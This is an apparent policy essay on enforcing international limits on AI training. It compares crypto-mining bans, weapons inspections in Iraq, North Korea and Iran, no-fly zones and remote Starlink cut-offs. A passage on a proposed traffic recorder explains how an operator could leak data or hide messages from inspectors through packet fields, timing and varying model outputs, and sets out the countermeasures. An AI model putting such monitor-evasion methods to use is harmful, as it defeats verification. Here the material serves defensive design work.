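Seizing mining machines takes many people even where the state is in control, as a raid in Tehran in April 2026 shows. Residents' reports help the city's power distributor find suspicious sites. The distributor's staff needed the security police and a court order to enter this one, a commercial unit, according to the news agency ILNA (2026). The unit contained 110 machines and a Starlink satellite internet terminal. If the miners were using the terminal, disconnecting the building's ordinary internet line would not have stopped them.

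To get more reports, Tavanir raised its maximum reward for revealing an illegal site from 200 million to 300 million tomans. It also pays 1.5 million tomans for each machine found.

Iran's parliament is now trying to make illegal mining unprofitable. On 2 December 2026 it approved the main article of a bill under which illegal miners would pay for their electricity at the much higher export price, plus a fine of two to four times that amount. Under the text published by IRIB, the state would also take the machines and cut the site's electricity or gas for three to six months. Repeat offenders could go to prison. If a site has no legal connection, and so no meter, the court would assume at least a year's consumption based on the number and power of the machines. Site owners who didn't know about the mining would keep their supply.

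The bill would also require telecommunications companies to give the energy and oil ministries data that could reveal unusual consumption. It had not passed by 4 December, when a deputy energy minister told IRIB he hoped it soon would. The higher price could change miners' calculations, but only for those who are caught.

### Which levers work without local staff

All four governments needed police to seize machines. In Kosovo, police could usually get to a site, though this did the government some political damage. In Iran, they could usually get to one with a court order. In Abkhazia, they needed court permission to enter a home, and that was enough to protect many small miners.

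Raising the price of electricity only works if there are meters and someone can read them and collect the money. The government in Pristina had the power lines to the north but could not get people there to pay. Disconnecting a single building also requires the neighbours to let a technician through, and an owner with a hidden cable or a generator can keep mining afterwards.

An outside supplier can cut power without local cooperation. Russia reduced the electricity available in Abkhazia by not sending more, and no Abkhaz official had to agree. This worked only because Abkhazia could not meet its own needs, and the shortage hit hospitals and homes as hard as miners. An enforcer that tried this deliberately would turn people with no stake in mining against the rule.

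Legal ways to mine reduce the need for raids if miners prefer them. In these cases miners mostly did not, because permits were unavailable or worth less to them than free electricity. Transnistria, another Russian-backed territory, legalised mining in 2018, which removed the conflict with miners by giving up the restriction. *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how free Russian gas made the territory a near-perfect place to mine.

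### Why AI is easier to control

Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and needs only a little data from the network, so 13,000 of them spread across thousands of homes can earn as much as they would in one building. An owner who spread 13,000 H100s across Abkhaz villages would lose the fast links that a large training run needs, and would have to use slower methods or train smaller models.

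AI chips also cost much more than mining machines. Kayhan reports that about 800 machines seized in the Iranian province of Yazd were worth 22 billion tomans, or well under $1,000 each at the market exchange rate of the time. An eight-chip H100 server cost some $280,000 in the Earthmade order. A miner who loses 20 machines can buy more within weeks, but an AI company that loses 20 servers loses $5.6 million and may find nobody willing to sell it replacements. A single successful raid should therefore deter AI companies far more than it deters miners.

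Skilled staff are another constraint. Someone who can wire a garage can run a mining farm, but a large training run needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. There are fewer of these people, they have other job offers, and any of them might tell outsiders about the project.

These advantages are smaller at smaller sites. The 49 machines in the Abkhaz village drew 162 kilowatts, enough to power about 160 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about six months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Running a finished model is more like mining than training is, because small, scattered groups of chips can do it. For that kind of work, the mining bans are probably a good guide to what an enforcer should expect.

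### Why AI is harder to control

A mining machine can only mine, so finding one is nearly enough to prove the offence. An AI accelerator looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. Police who raid an AI site would therefore also need someone who can determine what the chips have been computing, preferably before the owner can delete the records.

Electricity prices have much less influence on AI than on mining. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a mining machine that runs all year uses about $2,900 worth of power, several times what the Yazd machines were worth. A tenfold price increase would ruin most miners. An H100 uses about $880 worth of power a year and earns about $17,500 if it rents for $2 an hour. After the same increase, its rental income would still be about twice its power bill.

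Cutting off electricity works better than raising its price, but an AI company can afford to generate its own. A site with 10,000 H100s running on diesel burns 60,000 litres a day, which would cost $60,000 at $1 a litre, while the chips would rent for $480,000 a day. Few miners could afford that much fuel. An enforcer that controls the roads could still stop the diesel tankers.

Rationing electricity would slow AI training but might not prevent it. If a cluster had power for only two hours a day, as Abkhazia did in December 2024, a training run that normally takes a month would take about a year. The cluster could save its progress before each cut, though restarting thousands of chips every day would waste some of the two hours.

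Miners also need a constant connection because the puzzle changes every few minutes, whereas a training run inside one building doesn't need one. Analysts can estimate the total amount of Bitcoin mining from how fast the network solves its puzzles, even without knowing where the machines are. AI computing leaves no such public trace, so an enforcer might not notice that a large amount of it was being done in secret.

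Finally, a mining ban can succeed without being complete. Kosovo, Abkhazia and Iran wanted to prevent blackouts, and shutting down half of the illegal machines would have helped considerably. Once police seize a mining machine, it stops using electricity. But a treaty against large AI training runs can fail because of one site that nobody found in time, and seizing the servers afterwards does not recover a model that the owner has already copied.

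## What can be done when inspectors are refused entry?

Police enforcing the mining bans could usually get into a suspicious building eventually, but international inspectors cannot force their way in. If a host state refuses them entry, they can only report the refusal and wait for other governments to act. No AI treaty yet provides for such inspections, so the closest evidence comes from weapons inspections in Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

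### What inspectors would check at an AI site

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at a declared site, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show, using a method called compute accounting, that the chips had too little unexplained time to break the rule.

That leaves very little room for gaps. The draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 would need about 694,000 hours to do that much computing. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year:

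694,000 ÷ 87,600,000 ≈ 0.8%

The operator would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip time. If 1% of the chips are out of service at any moment, which would be normal, then the chips listed as under repair account for enough chip time on their own for a forbidden run. Someone has to check in person whether those chips are broken.

Remote readings rarely settle whether a site is breaking the limits. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of test. An odd power reading is a reason to ask for entry, but it proves little by itself. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until remote monitoring is much more secure. Nuclear inspectors also still need access. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000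 seals in nuclear facilities, but people have to maintain the cameras and check the seals.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the others. Sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied.

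In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but failed to discover a large secret programme to enrich uranium, even though some of the work was going on at Tuwaitha, a site they visited. They checked the material that Iraq declared and had little power to look elsewhere.

Iraq did have something to hide when it first refused inspectors. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces kept a team of 44 in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about nuclear weapons.

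UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme through trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large store of hidden documents. For inspectors of AI computing power, the equivalents would be chip sales records and a well-placed whistleblower.

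In August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's new inspections, and at the end of October it also stopped UNSCOM's monitoring of known sites. Iraq agreed to cooperate again in November under threat of attack, but UNSCOM soon reported further obstruction. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and did not return for almost four years. During that time the UN still controlled Iraq's legal trade, American and British aircraft patrolled the no-fly zones, and from 2000 the IAEA checked some declared uranium once a year. None of these measures could show what was happening inside a suspected weapons plant.

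Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while an American invasion force gathered nearby. In under four months, UNSCOM's successor carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

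The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors of 2003 were closer to the truth than the governments that distrusted them. The group also thought that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, which gave him a reason to keep inspectors out even with no stockpile to hide. A refusal is therefore a good reason to suspect a violation, though it is poor evidence of what is in the building.

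### North Korea, 1992 to 2009

North Korea admitted in 1992 that it had separated plutonium, a nuclear explosive, on one occasion. IAEA inspectors analysed samples from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and concluded that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked in February 1993 to see two undeclared sites that probably held waste from the separation, North Korea refused and soon announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

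The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze the reactor and the plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, which were never finished. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon with cameras and seals, and the freeze there held for eight years.

The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb, and stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another agreement, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The IAEA has since had to follow the programme mainly from satellite images.

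Those images can miss major facilities. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of what they said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Outsiders had not identified it, although it was at Yongbyon, the most closely watched nuclear site in the country.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly, but the country kept building weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored compliance. The inspectors' suspicion in 1992 that North Korea was hiding plutonium still appears correct, though nobody has been able to verify how much it had made by then.

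### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, so nobody has ever inspected the plant. The agency still does not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Days later Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, according to RFE/RL's Radio Farda (2025).

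Iran let inspectors visit some undamaged sites in 2025 and the Bushehr power station in September 2026. But they have not been inside the bombed facilities, which were also targets in the war that began in February 2026. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the agency's figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% is for the stock on 13 June 2025, not the current stock. If Iran enriched it further, that amount could be enough for up to ten weapons.

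Satellites provide some information. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild Iran's damaged facilities. Images also show vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan, but not what they are carrying. The agency says it cannot rule out that nuclear material has been diverted, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews notes that this is a failure of verification, not evidence of diversion. Nobody will know how accurate the agency's last estimate was until inspectors or Iran can account for the material.

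Other governments have mostly responded with diplomatic and economic pressure. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025. A year later the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, where the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the three European governments and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency has proposed smaller, "incremental" steps.

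Iran's conditions have broadened. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war was definitively over and Iran's demands were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He suspected that the inspections were meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

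The deputy minister's suspicion is convenient for Iran, but an accurate damage report would help an attacker decide what to bomb next. An inspection of an AI data centre would help an attacker in the same way if it recorded where the chips and cooling pumps were.

### Presumption, embargo and sanctions

The mildest response is to count refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that the host cannot gain by withholding evidence. The first penalties should be reversible, because the presumption that a host is hiding a violation can be wrong, as it was in Iraq. For example, a suspension of chip deliveries can end the day inspectors get in, as with the American deadlines for end-use checks in China.

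Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP, and an operator that did not let treaty staff examine its data could lose permission for the run. Other states would not have to prove that a developer intended to build superintelligence (AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity), because any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build it.

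States that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans on non-members or on members that broke the rules. If those measures failed, the draft treaty would let members act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They would first go through a dispute process, so that a misunderstanding did not lead to force.

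An embargo does little about chips that a state already has. Sanctions on North Korea have been in place for two decades, but a site with 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in about three days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in seven hours. Inspectors living on site would notice sooner, unless the host expelled them first.

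Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the world's AI chips would give other states years to react to a violation, because the violator would have to build new factories. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips for supervised use, even though this would give other states less warning.

The draft would be easier to enforce against small states than against the United States and China, its two leaders. They would be the only initial members of its executive council, which would have to approve challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites). The council's decisions to take action would require consensus. Read on its own, that rule would let either country block an inspection of its own data centres, though both would keep using their own intelligence services.

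### Sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can restrain each other without a treaty. It reasons that no state can safely let a rival build superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so each will be ready to sabotage the other's project. Each will then hold back from building its own because it expects sabotage. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

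Hendrycks and colleagues list responses in order of escalation, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and they present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the great powers' current position. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections.

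*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the objection that developers could learn to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protecting a project completely is very hard. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave the centre exposed to disloyal staff. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres.

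That reply is fairly convincing for the world's largest supercomputers, but less so for a site with 10,000 H100s, which could fit in a much smaller tunnel. Eslami says that Iran built underground nuclear sites because of American and Israeli threats, so the threat of attack can itself lead a state to build underground.

A different problem with covert sabotage is that the victim may not notice it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 interruptions in 54 days while it trained a model on 16,384 H100s. That is almost eight a day, so a few more might look like bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues count such cover as an advantage for the saboteur because it reduces the diplomatic damage. But if the developer blames faulty hardware, the sabotage can delay its work without deterring it, because deterrence requires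 the developer to know that somebody is willing to act.

Iran is the best available test of how sabotage and bombing affect a nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 did much greater damage, and the IAEA has seen no repairs, but they also left the agency unable to say where the most dangerous material is. Similarly, if a data centre's owner had already copied the trained model, bombing the centre could destroy the chips but leave the attacker not knowing who had the model.

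### When a threat deters

In the simplest account, a threat deters a violation if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If detection always leads to punishment and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter a violation. For a Malaysian operator with a $70 million contract to rent chips to a Chinese company, that means a penalty of more than $350 million. If the chance of detection were 80%, the penalty would have to be more than $87.5 million.

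Uncertain attribution makes the required penalty much larger. Suppose that monitors have a 20% chance of noticing a secret training run, can show who was responsible half of the time, and get governments to punish the culprit in half of those cases:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

The penalty now has to exceed 20 times the gain. There are many ways to obscure who is responsible for AI computing. For example, a shell company in one country can rent chips in a second country for a laboratory in a third, and all three governments can deny knowing about it.

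Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of these chances. A state with nuclear weapons may doubt that anybody would bomb it over a training run, however large the threatened damage. It may also doubt threats that would hurt the enforcer, such as cutting off a country that packages the enforcer's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to state in advance which action would bring which response. This would reduce misunderstandings, but it would not necessarily make the threats believable.

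A state must also believe that it will be safer if it complies. Iraq let inspectors back in and destroyed missiles at their request, but was invaded anyway. If Iran's leaders expect more bombing whether or not they open the tunnels, the threat gives them no reason to open them. No realistic penalty can deter a government that believes superintelligence would make it unbeatable, so an enforcer has to rely on stopping the project instead.

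### Chips in return for access

Another option is to offer access to AI chips in return for accepting inspections. Under the draft treaty, members could keep using the chips if they accepted supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use their chips could replace export bans on whole countries.

North Korea's eight-year freeze is good evidence that a bargain like this can keep inspectors at a site controlled by a hostile government. But the inspectors could verify only the frozen facilities at Yongbyon, and they had to leave when the aid stopped.

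An enforcer could reduce the second risk by delivering chips in instalments. A country that received 10,000 chips at once could expel the inspectors the next day and keep all the chips. If it received 1,000 every three months, expelling the inspectors would put later deliveries at risk. Chips with expiring licences would have a similar effect, if anyone builds them. Either method would work only if the host gave inspectors regular access and continued to need foreign chips. China, for example, might accept the first batch and use the time to expand its own production.

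### Inspections that protect secrets

Hosts have reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and the reports badly damaged UNSCOM's standing. At an AI site, a dishonest inspector could steal a model worth billions of dollars.

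Under the draft treaty, inspectors could see training data and code only under supervision, with a log kept of what they looked at, and could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Military data centres could have less intrusive checks than commercial ones, though other members might consider this unfair. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied. The host would still have to let the system in and give it the code that the chips actually run.

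Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no access to code. Technicians would join, say, 128 chips with fast cables but connect the group to the outside only through a slow link. The link could carry answers to users' questions but not the much larger amount of data needed for a training run spread over many groups. The host would have to let technicians into the server hall to fit the slow links, and let inspectors return later to check that nobody had added a faster one.

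### Equipment that both sides can check

A monitoring device creates a new problem, because each side may distrust a device supplied by the other. The host may suspect that it is stealing secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that it leaves out information. Cankaya and colleagues propose a recorder that works without a processor that both sides have to trust.

The recorder would sit on every data line between the AI cluster and the outside world. It would calculate a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for each batch of data going in or out. Only the hashes would go to the inspectors, through a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any computing, would give the operator an identical copy, so the operator could check that the inspectors received only hashes.

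The operator would have to keep the original data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and ask for the data behind them. A secure facility would check that the data matched the hashes and rerun the declared work, without showing the inspectors the contents. The inspectors could check only a sample, because if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

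An operator might hide messages in the small technical fields that accompany internet data, or in the timing of each packet. The recorder would therefore overwrite the free fields with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. To generate these random numbers, each side would commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two so neither side could choose the result.

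One large leak would remain, because an AI model's answers can vary slightly when a computer repeats the same work, and an operator could use those variations to carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that produces exactly the same answer every time could prevent most of this leakage, and they report recent progress on it.

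The recorder exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but specialists would then have to try to defeat it. The recorder is meant to catch the results of secret work as they leave the cluster, and would not stop the cluster from doing that work. It would do much less to deter a government that could use the results inside the building or needed only a short answer from them.

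For the system to work, the host would have to route every line through the recorder, let inspectors watch the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters, store the traffic for as long as the agreement required, and hand over whatever the inspectors later picked. If the host unplugged the recorder, the hashes would stop and the inspectors would know almost at once that something was wrong. But they would not be able to see what happened next, just as the IAEA could not after North Korea disabled its cameras.

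## How does digital enforcement differ from guarding a physical boundary?

When a host state keeps inspectors out, other governments can still try, without its consent, to control what crosses its borders or airspace, or to disable equipment inside the country over a network. For 12 years, American and British aircraft kept Iraqi planes out of much of Iraq's airspace. More recently, companies have remotely disabled satellite terminals and farm machines in places their staff could not safely visit. Although none of these cases involved AI chips, the people subject to the controls wanted them to fail.

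### The no-fly zones over Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United States, Britain and France barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect the Kurds from Saddam Hussein's forces. In August 1992 they imposed a second no-fly zone south of the 32nd parallel to protect Shia Muslims. In 1996 the Americans and British moved the southern line north to the 33rd parallel, and the two zones then covered about 60% of Iraq. Iraq never accepted the zones, and no UN resolution explicitly authorised them.

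The patrols needed a large, permanent force. The northern zone took about 45 aircraft and 1,400 people at Incirlik, an air base in Turkey, while aircraft for the southern zone flew from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and carriers in the Gulf. Crews flew well over 200,000 missions in all, at a cost of around $1 billion a year. The patrols could operate without Iraq's consent only because neighbouring countries agreed to host them. Turkey's parliament had to renew its permission every six months.

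The patrols kept Iraqi warplanes out most of the time. When a MiG-25 entered the southern zone in December 1992, an American fighter shot it down. The Kurds elected their own parliament that year and governed much of the north from then on. Air power was only part of the reason. Coalition troops had also entered the north in 1991, and Iraq's army had withdrawn from much of the Kurdish area that autumn.

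The zones did much less to control what happened on the ground. In the south, Iraqi troops kept attacking rebels and villages, and engineers drained the marshes where many people had taken refuge. By 2000 about 90% of the marshland had dried out, partly because of dams upstream in other countries. In August 1996 more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers with tanks captured Erbil, a city inside the northern zone, at the invitation of one of two rival Kurdish parties. The United States responded by firing cruise missiles at air defences in the south, hundreds of kilometres from Erbil, and extending the southern zone.

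Guarding the no-fly zones over Iraq was also dangerous for people who had broken no rule. In April 1994 two American fighters mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. From late 1998 Iraq regularly fired at the patrols, though it never shot down a piloted aircraft. The patrols bombed Iraqi radars and missile sites in return, and Iraq accused them of killing many civilians.

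A similar patrol over a country with hidden data centres could stop chips from arriving by plane, but it would not affect chips already there unless the pilots bombed the data centres.

### Russia's lost Starlink terminals

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects users through a small portable dish. SpaceX never officially supplied it to Russia, but Russian forces bought dishes through grey-market dealers and used them to communicate and to guide drones, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026). SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* explains that the company left it on in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Kyiv's request. SpaceX therefore couldn't separate the two armies' dishes by location alone.

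SpaceX first limited how fast a terminal could move, which affected attack drones but not dishes on the ground. The Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions* puts this limit at 75 km/h, and other reports give figures from 70 to 90 km/h. Ukraine and SpaceX then introduced a whitelist of approved terminals and disconnected all others. To register, civilians had to visit a public service centre once, while businesses could register online. According to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, soldiers used a separate secure channel and did not have to hand over their account data.

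SpaceX cut off the unlisted terminals on 5 February 2026. A Ukrainian analyst told The Moscow Times that Russian infantry lost track of what was happening on either side of them and that drones could no longer send back data in real time. The effect on Russian attacks was less clear. One Ukrainian marine officer told The Kyiv Independent that assaults had slowed, but the chief of staff of another corps had noticed no difference.

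The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Ukraine regained about 400 square kilometres because the cut-off "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russia's capabilities, according to Hlushchenko (2026), in *Ukraine regained significant territory after Starlink was blocked for Russian forces*. The cut-off probably helped, but it was not the only cause. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation in the south had begun a month earlier, according to Mondo's *Ukrajina jednim potezom izazvala haos na frontu*. The Kremlin had also restricted Telegram, a messaging app that its own soldiers relied on. Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна відбила територію після блокування мережі Starlink для росіян* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency believed Russia still had the overall advantage in most kinds of fighting in March.

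Some Ukrainian soldiers lost their connection too. Many used terminals that they or volunteers had bought privately, and those whose units had not submitted a list were cut off along with the Russians. One officer said the shutdown left two of her combat positions without communications (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Her unit brought in another system.

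Russian units went back to radios, cables and Wi-Fi relays, which were slower to set up and easier to jam. Ukraine's counterintelligence service said it had detained people whom Russia had recruited to register terminals under Ukrainian identities. Such registrations had limited value because a registered terminal still reveals its location when it connects, so SpaceX can block it if it is on the Russian side of the front. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* that by October Russia was guiding some drones through Rassvet, its own satellite network, although analysts described it as small and partly broken.

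### The same limit on Ukraine's drones

Eight months after the Russian cut-off, a similar speed limit affected Ukrainian drones. On the night of 13 October 2026, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above about 160 km/h. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces had no warning and that several missions failed. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

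Full speed returned on 24 October, but on 12 November Zelensky said the limit was back. By late November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, two military sources told The Kyiv Independent (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Ukraine lost many strike drones there and cancelled some missions. Ground units with stationary terminals hardly noticed the change, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026), which has the fullest account of who was affected.

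Nobody has taken responsibility for the Starshield speed restrictions. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says the US government controls Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says Musk decides Starlink's speed under a commercial contract. Reuters' sources traced the October order to the White House, while The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave it himself. SpaceX denies that anything changed, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US*. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the inspector general called it a contractual matter. Washington was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

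Ukrainian operators switched some interceptor drones back to older radio links. One manufacturer designed a strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just below the limit. Ukraine also used an Israeli satellite service for one attack on a bridge, though that service needs specialist operators.

Governments that buy American AI chips will probably notice that a control Washington described as a defence against smugglers could also be used to pressure a friendly government in an unrelated dispute. The Ukrainian case suggests that the buyer might not find out who made the decision.

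### Scam compounds and stolen harvesters

Criminal groups on Myanmar's border with Thailand run large compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, commit online fraud. Militias control much of the area. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, wired internet and fuel to several places on the Myanmar side. The compounds turned to generators and used Starlink heavily, though it had no licence to operate in Myanmar.

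In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam compounds. A few days earlier, Myanmar's army had raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand around that time. Because the two events came so close together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to people leaving. Some workers reportedly moved to other compounds nearby. Clinics, aid workers and opponents of the military government in Myanmar also depend on Starlink, so blocking terminals by area can cut them off. SpaceX did not say how many terminals, if any, it had disabled by mistake.

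In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of them about 1,100 km to Chechnya. An unnamed contact told CNN that the dealer could track the machines by satellite navigation and had locked them remotely, so the new owners could not start the harvesters. The contact also said the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock and could sell the machines for parts anyway. Nobody has established publicly whether the harvesters ran again.

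The dealer knew where its stolen property was and made it less useful, but could not get it back. Like the thieves, an owner of smuggled AI chips would have plenty of time and full physical access to the machine.

### Six points of comparison

| | Physical boundary | Digital enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cooperation it needs | Guards, and neighbours who provide bases or close their own borders | The maker or network company, and sometimes the device's owner |
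| Where the enforcer applies force | At a line that people or goods must cross | In the device, or in a service that it needs |
| Cost of covering more sites | Rises with the length of the line and the number of crossings | High at first, then low for each extra device |
| How precisely it can choose a target | By vehicle, shipment or area | By serial number, account, speed or location |
| How a breach becomes visible | Someone sees or records a crossing | A device goes silent or answers from the wrong place |
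| How failures spread | Often one crossing at a time | One flaw or wrong setting can affect every device |

The strength of a digital control depends heavily on where it acts. SpaceX cuts off a terminal from within its own network, and a Russian soldier can't change a satellite by opening his dish. The harvester's lock, by contrast, was inside a machine the thieves held. AI chips are more like the harvester, because they can train a model inside one building without any outside service.

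Rented computing power is closer to Starlink, because the provider can cut off a customer remotely. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out chips keep records, verify customers and cut off those that break the rules. If a Malaysian provider closes the account of a customer in Shenzhen, the customer has no chip to unlock. The American remote-access rule depends on this, although the United States must first persuade the provider to act.

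Digital controls are much cheaper to extend than physical ones. SpaceX could disable 2,500 terminals without sending anyone to Myanmar, whereas a second no-fly zone over Iraq needed more bases, aircraft and crews. Patrolling Iraq cost 80 to 400 times as much as the estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of landmark servers. That comparison overstates the digital method's advantage, since landmarks only locate chips, while the patrols could stop planes by force.

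The precision of digital enforcement depends on the enforcer's records. With a whitelist, the enforcer disconnects every device that is not listed, which catches unknown smugglers but also honest users who have not registered. With a blacklist, it disconnects only the listed devices, which spares honest users but misses unknown smugglers. An offline licence works like a whitelist, because a chip without one stops working. If all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips needed licences and clerks made mistakes with 0.1% of them, about 20,000 chips would wrongly stop working.

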